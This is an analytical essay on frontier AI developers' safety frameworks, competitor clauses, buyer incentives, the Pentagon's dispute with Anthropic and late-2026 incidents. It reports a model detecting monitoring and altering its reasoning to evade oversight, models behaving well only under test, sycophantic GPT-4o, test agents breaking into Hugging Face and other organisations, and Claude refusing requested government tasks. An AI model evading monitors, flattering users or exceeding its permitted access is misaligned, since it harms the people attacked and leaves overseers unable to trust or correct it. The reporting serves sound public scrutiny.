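In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic would have to add stricter protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if tests showed, for example, that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and leaving the higher levels until it knew more.

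PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the expensive part of Anthropic's original commitment, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit. xAI released a draft as the summit opened and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to publish it.

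| Developer | First framework | Rule on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind capabilities |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | No release if risk is still "high" after safeguards, and no further development if it is still "critical" |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Put release or development on hold, or take other measures such as more precise tests |
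| Meta | February 2025 | No release at "high" risk, and no further development at "critical" |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | No capability level at which development must stop |

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted a safety framework by early 2026. The five companies in the table all promised to test for dangerous capabilities, and all covered biological weapons.

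Firm duties to stop development have spread less well. OpenAI and Meta wrote stopping rules, and OpenAI's was at least as clear as Anthropic's. But each company set its own thresholds, judged its own results and could rewrite the policy. Meta would stop development only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the rule might not apply if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model.

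The break-even condition helps explain the difference. Publishing a framework costs a developer little, and anyone can check whether it has been published. Halting a frontier model could cost the developer billions in lost sales (*f* in the condition), and outsiders can rarely tell whether it should have halted.

Rivals copied at least one burdensome practice. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block help with biological and chemical weapons. They sometimes block innocent requests, which annoys customers. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies have since added similar classifiers for biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubts that Anthropic would have achieved such strong protection without a policy like the RSP, because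 the work required help from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky led the writing of the third version, so he is not a neutral judge, but he also says he is unsure whether the protection was worth the effort.

### Why the other developers followed

Anthropic takes some credit for the other frameworks, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs within a few months of its own (three months for OpenAI and eight for Google DeepMind). But in the announcement reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company credits ARC Evals (now METR), a non-profit group that tests AI models, with originating the approach. Karnofsky recalls working with the group in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. Other developers could therefore have adopted it without Anthropic's example.

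Governments were also pressing for such policies. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. In October, about five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it was writing a policy for managing risk as its models improved. OpenAI may have quickly copied Anthropic, or it may have already begun the work before the announcement.

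For Meta and xAI, government pressure is the better explanation. They could have copied Anthropic at any time from September 2023, but waited more than 16 months and then published on or just before the deadline they had agreed to at Seoul. Still, the governments at Seoul asked for something leading companies had already shown was feasible, so Anthropic's example may have influenced Meta and xAI through the governments' request. That would be closer to a leading firm's practice becoming a minimum standard than to rivals matching it to win customers or staff.

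Companies also had reason to expect regulation. By the Paris summit, the European Union had passed its AI Act and was drafting a code of practice that called for safety frameworks. A developer that expected the law to require a framework lost little by writing one early. California's SB 53 now requires frameworks, so newer ones are even weaker evidence of voluntary copying.

Staff who change employers may carry ideas with them. Karnofsky, for instance, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 after helping to develop the idea of safety frameworks with METR. But Anthropic's founders, the best-known people to have moved, left OpenAI before either company had a framework. Staff movement is also not fully separate from Amodei's explanation, since he thinks good practices spread partly through recruits.

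Anthropic's example probably hastened the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The evidence does not show that either company would have gone without one.

### Grades from an outside panel

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. The grades cover much more than frameworks, including current harms, governance and openness.

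| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved closer to Anthropic. Meta and xAI improved between the first two editions, when both published frameworks, but their grades then stayed at D. In a race to the top, they should have kept improving.

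The institute changed the questions and some of the judges between editions, so a difference of half a grade may mean little. The low grades themselves are harder to dismiss. In July 2025, no company earned more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people, and losing that control is the danger that most worries many of the people who wrote the frameworks.

### Shorter tests and competitor clauses

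In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. A person who tested GPT-4 recalled that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation can save time when testing for known dangers but helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for. That spring Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, weeks before publishing the model's safety document.

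The same month, OpenAI revised its framework and added a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards because of what rivals do. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. Google DeepMind had added a similar qualification in February, making its use of some safeguards depend on whether other developers adopted them.

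Anthropic had a competitor clause before either of them. In the first RSP, the clause was a footnote covering an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic widened it in October 2024 to cover any rival about to pass one of its capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. METR had recommended some such flexibility from the start, in an introduction to RSPs, which Karnofsky quotes. But under METR's version, a developer using the clause would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

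So the competitor clause may have spread as the frameworks did. It has a sensible purpose, since one developer's restraint achieves little if a careless rival releases an equally dangerous model the next week. But if every developer has such a clause, each can cite the others. Suppose one developer weakens its safeguards because it wrongly believes a rival has done so. The rival then has a genuine reason to use its own clause. OpenAI's conditions should slow this process, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

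Anthropic loosened other parts of its policy before 2026. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The company admitted on its policy updates page that its latest tests had been three days late and that some had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), few employees could carry out such a theft, and the larger danger was that many outside users would get round the model's safeguards. That reasoning may be sound, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement shortly before it would have had to meet it, when it activated ASL-3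 for the first time later in May 2025.

### The end of the pause pledge

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its RSP with version 3.0. The company had previously described the RSP as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out that the new version drops this language. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as maintaining its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model is now only a recommendation.

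Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but they depend on its competitors. An appendix to the policy, which stood largely unchanged in version 3.4 that July, lists three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
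| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt for no more than it cost the competitor | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

In the first case, Anthropic will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. Under version 3.4, Anthropic also counts this threshold as met if it sees or expects AI progress at twice its earlier pace, probably because AI is doing the research.

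The third commitment is an attempt to write a race to the top into the policy, and Williams and Freund want other companies to copy it. The first two leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all close to a highly capable model, and two of the rivals have excellent safeguards while the third has none. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first commitment does not apply. The second does not apply either, because one rival is careless, and Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay.

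This gap soon mattered in practice. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build, while a company document dated the day before concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model fell short of it. But the first commitment also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that only a few months often separate the leading American developers, so Anthropic will seldom have that evidence. It can still slow down when the policy does not require it, and chose to do so that month.

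### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. In its current policy, it warns that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Some of the old requirements may also have been beyond any one company. RAND, an American research institute, judged the highest level of security for a model's weights "currently not possible" in a report that Anthropic cites. Karnofsky thought Anthropic might well reach its next thresholds within two years, and saw no way to have the required security ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or severely restricting its models.

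The thresholds were also harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Karnofsky concludes that a company that paused on such evidence would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

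He also worried that if crossing a threshold meant a ruinous pause, the company's employees would have a reason to decide that the model hadn't crossed it. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of a junior researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the resulting risks. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement.

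That sequence supports Karnofsky's point about incentives, but it also supports critics who think Anthropic gives up commitments when they start to matter. Long before, a commenter on Anthropic's original announcement had predicted that the company would probably not pause to wait for good enough safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has more or less given up hard commitments and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable. He credits it with being honest about this, but asks why any other company should make a commitment if Anthropic can't.

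Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in the Axios article *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that all the developers "succumb to the incentives". He blames them for the race itself because they did not push to turn their voluntary promises into law.

The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky stresses that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had reserved the right from the start to respond to rivals, though he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One commenter on his essay replied that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment to him as conditional on what other companies did. The footnote means that the old pledge was never strictly unconditional, but readers had good reason to think it was, and Anthropic benefited from their trust.

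Williams and Freund were negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They still regret losing the pledge to pause, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They also say that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could loosen if rivals had weaker ones, but now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. When Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which is probably most of the time, the new policy no longer favours caution.

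In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals with deadlines, and Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports cover some models it uses only internally, and in March 2026 Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that published anything comparable. The reports also let an outside group disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

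According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic also met one of its goals almost three months early by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic judged its own success, though against a target it had set in advance. These measures make its safety work more visible, but they do not oblige it to stop when the risk is too high.

### Adler's case for a minimum standard

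Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025 that nobody should rely on a race to the top. He accepts that competition can produce some safety improvements, but he objects that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer is safe enough. He wants minimum safety practices to "lift up the floor". The 17-month wait for Meta's framework illustrates the problem, because a capable developer can do a great deal in that time.

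Suppose four careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 20% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%. If a race to the top among the careful four halved their risks, the total would fall only to about 22%. A minimum standard that cut the fifth developer's risk to 5% would reduce the total to about 9%, even if the other four did nothing more.

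Anthropic can reply that it never expected its example to be enough. It wrote the RSP partly to give legislators a model, and it counts the frameworks now required in California, New York and Europe as a success. It also thinks outside bodies with authority over all relevant developers could best apply its recommendations. So Adler and Anthropic largely agree that voluntary competition needs to be backed by law. But the California and New York laws set minimum standards for disclosure more than for safety.

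A stronger reply draws on Karnofsky's experience with the RSP, where he found that strict commitments written in advance could direct effort to the wrong precautions, such as protecting model weights at the expense of ordinary security. Legislators could make the same mistake and would find it harder to correct. That risk is a good reason to make a minimum standard easy to revise, but it does not explain how competition alone would raise standards at a developer that ignores it.

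### Whether a cautious entrant speeds up the race

Other critics think Anthropic has made the race more dangerous. Several of its founders had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and their research on scaling showed competitors that larger models trained on more data would keep improving. They then started another company to build such models. According to Perrigo, Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable AI system then available to the public.

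Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that a leading company can do more to raise others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks Anthropic has resolved this tension in favour of speed. His complaints, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, include computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

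Amodei answered Calvin with a list of costly choices, including delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biological questions aggressively, supporting SB 53 and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these had a substantial cost but thinks that other considerations forced some of them. Anthropic's defenders can also point out that it held back Claude in 2022 and ChatGPT started the race anyway. This shows that the race could start without Anthropic, but Anthropic's later models may still have sped it up.

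Whether a careful company reduces the total risk by entering the market depends on how much safer its rivals become and how much they speed up. Suppose three developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the total is about 27%. A more careful fourth developer enters with a 4% chance, and its example brings the others down to 8%. The total falls to about 25%. But if the extra competition also makes the three hurry, so that they end up at 9% instead of 8%, the total rises to about 28%.

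Nobody can measure those points, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic. The formal models in which more firms make the race more dangerous do not settle the question, because they omit the possibility that firms copy each other's precautions. The frameworks' record supports a modest version of Amodei's claim. Rivals adopted similar policies and some similar safeguards, but little evidence suggests they accepted long delays because Anthropic had promised to. Version 3.0 further weakens his argument, because a rival that copies it takes on fewer obligations to stop, while Anthropic's models put as much competitive pressure on other firms as before.

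## Do buyers reward safer AI?

Safety frameworks have rarely caused long delays, but developers would have a reason to accept such delays if customers paid more for safer models. Jack Clark's bet that a safer technology makes more money depends on customers doing so. But "safety" can refer to several qualities of an AI model, and customers have more reason to pay for some than for others.

Reliability is the kind of safety that buyers have most reason to pay for. A company that lets an AI agent work on its software wants the agent to follow instructions and leave the customer database alone. Staff notice when it doesn't, and the company bears the loss. Amodei relied on this kind of safety when he told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand (summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025).

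Protection against misuse is harder to sell. It stops a stranger from using the model to write malware or plan a biological attack, so most of the people it protects are not customers. An ordinary user notices it mainly when it blocks an innocent request. A school or a bank may want it for a public chatbot, but other users look for models without it. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* describes "abliterated" models, which are copies of downloadable models modified to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Many are available on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

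Customers can hardly tell whether a developer is preventing rare catastrophes. A model with a small chance of causing one may do a year of office work just as well as a model with none. Even a customer who could tell them apart would have little reason to pay extra. Suppose an AI disaster would cost a company $500 million, and the annual risk would fall by 1 in 10,000 if every customer chose the safer developer. That reduction is worth $50,000 a year to the company. But if it is one of 10,000 similar customers, and the risk depends on how much business each developer gets, switching alone saves it only about $5 a year, so it would not pay $20,000 more to switch.

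### Alignment as product quality

Competition over reliability could still reduce the larger dangers if the work that makes models more reliable also makes them safer. Alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend, may do both. For example, training a model not to deceive an office manager might also make it less likely to deceive the people trying to control it.

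Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has already improved alignment, because the pressure to release new models has given developers strong incentives to build better tools for aligning them. Despite his title, he describes something close to a race to the top, since he says misalignment is falling.

His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in plain language, such as an AI agent discovering that its employer is hiding a fraud. One AI model then plays the user and invents the company's emails and software. Over many turns, it tries to get the model under test to deceive, flatter, sabotage or help with misuse. A second AI model reads the conversation and scores each kind of bad behaviour. Developers can average the scores over many situations, change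 the training and run the audit again. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, called this the first "alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning researchers can try small changes and keep the ones that improve the score.

Anthropic ran the first comparison itself, testing 14 models from several developers in 111 situations. Its Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates. Rinehart reports that Petri's misalignment scores fell sharply over 2025, though he gives no figures for the decline. He says Google and OpenAI made significant progress, as did Anthropic, but calls xAI "a different story altogether".

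Anthropic had a conflict of interest because it designed the test, ran it and came first, although it published the tool so that others could repeat the audit. The larger weakness in Rinehart's argument is that it doesn't show that competition caused the improvement. Developers might have improved their models because their staff worry about misalignment, or because an agent that cheats is no use to their own engineers. Competition for customers would be the better explanation if a developer with poor scores had lost business to one with good scores. xAI faced the same competition as the other developers but, by Rinehart's own account, did not make the same progress.

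Rinehart also relies on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies become safer mainly by making mistakes and correcting them, since nobody can predict most harms. This describes well how developers fix a chatbot that misreports its sources, but it is less reassuring about a mistake that nobody could correct afterwards. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not hold as models become much more capable, but he thinks that stopping development would also mean losing the knowledge needed to manage the danger.

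### Better behaviour that is harder to check

OpenAI has reported an even clearer improvement in its own models. In one of its internal tests of models operating a computer, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. These percentages are not comparable with Petri's scores.

OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Developers read this reasoning to find out why a model acts as it does. In tests of whether Astra could evade oversight, it began to detect the monitoring and altered its explanations, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI says Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning during complex tasks.

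These two results could cancel each other out. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of Sol's misaligned actions but only 40% of Astra's (both figures are invented). In 1,000 tasks, Sol would misbehave 188 times and the monitor would miss about 19 of those, while Astra would misbehave 34 times and the monitor would miss about 20. Customers would rightly find Astra more reliable, but about as much misbehaviour would go undetected.

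Car makers also improved what the testers measured, but a dashboard is as hard on the road as it is in a laboratory, whereas an AI model may behave well only when it detects a test. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote a draft of Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company calls this possibility "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Training against the misbehaviour that testers find can therefore make a model either more honest or better at hiding misbehaviour, and customers who judge by what they notice would reward both.

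### When users prefer flattery

Users can also reward a fault that they notice. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model began to praise almost anything people told it. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business plans or congratulating someone for stopping their medication.

OpenAI explained a week later that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The new signal weakened an older one that had limited flattery.

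Giving user approval more weight in training can push a model towards flattery. In a simplified example, suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if approval counts for a fifth of the total, but the flattering one wins by 7.5 to 6.5 if approval counts for half.

The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. After a weekend of public ridicule, OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, three days after the release, and finished about a day later.

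OpenAI could act so quickly because the fault was obvious to everyone and the old version was ready to use. A model that flattered more subtly might have kept users happy for much longer. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found, in experiments with about 1,600 people, that participants rated flattering answers as better, trusted them more and were more willing to use the model again. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and within days it brought the old model back for paying subscribers. The restored model did not include the April update, and many people had probably missed its warmth more than its praise, but OpenAI learned that some customers would object strongly to losing an agreeable model.

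Businesses have better reasons than individual users to resist flattery from AI. A law firm that uses AI to check contracts loses money if the model approves a bad clause. But individual users influence what businesses buy. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic's prospectus calls these users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because people who like Claude at home ask for it at work. In the prospectus, Anthropic also concedes that nobody yet fully understands how regular use affects mental health and social behaviour.

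### The Pentagon rejects two safeguards

In early 2026, one of Anthropic's largest potential customers objected to its safeguards. The US Defense Department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations broke down in late February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

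Hours after the announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI told reporters that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but Axios notes that critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of US citizens. The department understood what Anthropic's safeguards would do and moved its business to another supplier because of them. In the break-even condition, *g* was negative, as it was for New York garages that failed too many cars.

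Anthropic's direct loss of sales was small for its size. Its 2025 contract with the department was worth at most $200 million, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* gives the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion. The label also threatens other sales, because the government can stop its contractors and their suppliers from using Claude. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning to investors that the dispute could damage its reputation however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

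Consumers, by contrast, sent Claude to the top of Apple's App Store download charts within days. That is some evidence that a public refusal can attract users, but the app is free to download, and many of the new users may have been curious about a company in the news or glad to see someone defy the administration. They also arrived just after Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports, so if they cared about safety, they were responding to the widely reported refusal and not to Anthropic's safety policies as a whole.

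Anthropic's revenue kept growing very fast after the dispute. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports growth of 145% from the first quarter to the second and 45% from the second to the third. Together with the half-year total, those rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion for the three quarters. The government's actions did not cripple the company, but the figures don't show that its refusal caused the growth.

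New models explain Anthropic's sales better than its principles do. More than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames slower growth in the third quarter largely on a period of weaker models, when people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expects growth to recover because he thinks the newer Opus 5.5 is the best model available. If customers were paying mainly for Anthropic's principles, its sales should depend less on how its latest model compares with OpenAI's.

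### Two courts disagree

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled one designation invalid and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. But a court of appeals in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

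Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains the second court's reasons. Although the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was in use, the judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused tasks the government requested, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

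The military has a legitimate interest in knowing that its software will not refuse an order during an operation. But switching suppliers, which it did within hours, was enough to protect that interest. The label goes further because it can cost Anthropic sales to companies that don't object to its safeguards.

The court's reasoning could also apply to other developers, since all of them train their models and many send updates. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 17 former national security officials argued that no company could keep a commitment to safety if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in Claude Mythos, which has advanced cybersecurity capabilities. A customer that objects to a developer's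 safeguards may still want its most capable model, so a leading developer has more freedom to refuse than a weaker one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court of appeals to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it reverses this one too, federal contractors that rely on Claude run a legal risk.

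### What customers and insurers pay for

Surveys of business buyers provide limited evidence on whether they reward safer AI. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy as reasons for choosing a model. Security here mostly means keeping the customer's own data private, and a company can want that without caring whether the model would help someone else build a weapon.

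Some customers will pay much more for one AI model than another. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, freely downloadable models processed more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Anthropic's Claude models differ from those cheaper models in ability as well as safety, so these figures don't show how much of the premium, if any, customers pay for safety. A fairer test would compare the sales of two models with the same abilities and price but different scores on safety audits.

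Cheaper rivals also make it harder to recover the cost of safety that customers can't see. The Chinese company Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that American developers are calling for slower AI development because of both real safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears that governments will let those developers form a "safety cartel". OpenAI and Anthropic have also warned American policymakers about the dangers of powerful Chinese models. Those warnings may be correct, but they come from companies that compete with the Chinese developers, so buyers have to judge them much as car buyers had to judge Ford's advertisements in 1956.

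Insurers benefit financially from telling safe models from dangerous ones, and some now cover AI agents against ordinary failures such as a costly wrong answer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, for example, bases its cover on an audit against its own standard. Other insurers have moved away from covering AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude all harm from generative AI. A blanket exclusion treats every model alike, so it gives customers no reason to choose a careful developer.

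Developers may be unable to buy adequate insurance against the largest AI risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry might lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Developers therefore can't count on lower premiums for preventing one.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must disclose risks to the investment. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which became public on 26 October, warns in a passage quoted by Yeni Şafak that the company's precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without "similar constraints". The sales a safe firm loses through such a delay are *f* in the break-even condition.

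The loss could be large because new models bring in so much of the revenue. In the September draft that Wang and Soni saw, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Its revenue averaged $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter, so it would lose $560 million if holding back a model for a month cut that month's sales by a tenth.

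Releasing a dangerous model can also be expensive. The prospectus mentions the cost of withdrawing or retraining models whose dangerous abilities are discovered only after release, which would add to *l*. A rival's accident could also damage Anthropic's reputation. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. Anthropic cannot prevent a rival's accident by being careful itself, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports its warning that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar measures.

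Lawyers fill prospectuses with every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over one that the company left out. The warning about slower progress is therefore only weak evidence that safety has already hurt Anthropic's business much. But Mowshowitz thinks the document understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to make the company sound as much like a normal business as possible.

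In its draft prospectus, Anthropic wrote of reliable and secure AI that "the market will reward it", but also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. It included no figures showing that safety won customers, though it would have had good reason to if it had them. Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety research, but had said earlier in September that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in a sample week in July.

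## Outside evaluators and slower training: AI developers in late 2026

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that AI models had attacked real organisations while their developers were testing them. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

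At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also mentions an incident at Meta and reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's Attorney General called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigate the attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site and eventually six. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information, according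 to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a summary of reporting by Reuters. The researchers said the final report kept their main conclusions.

### The September pledges

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on developers to slow down. He proposed three steps: developers would first admit embedded evaluators, the industry would then coordinate the pace of its progress, and finally governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

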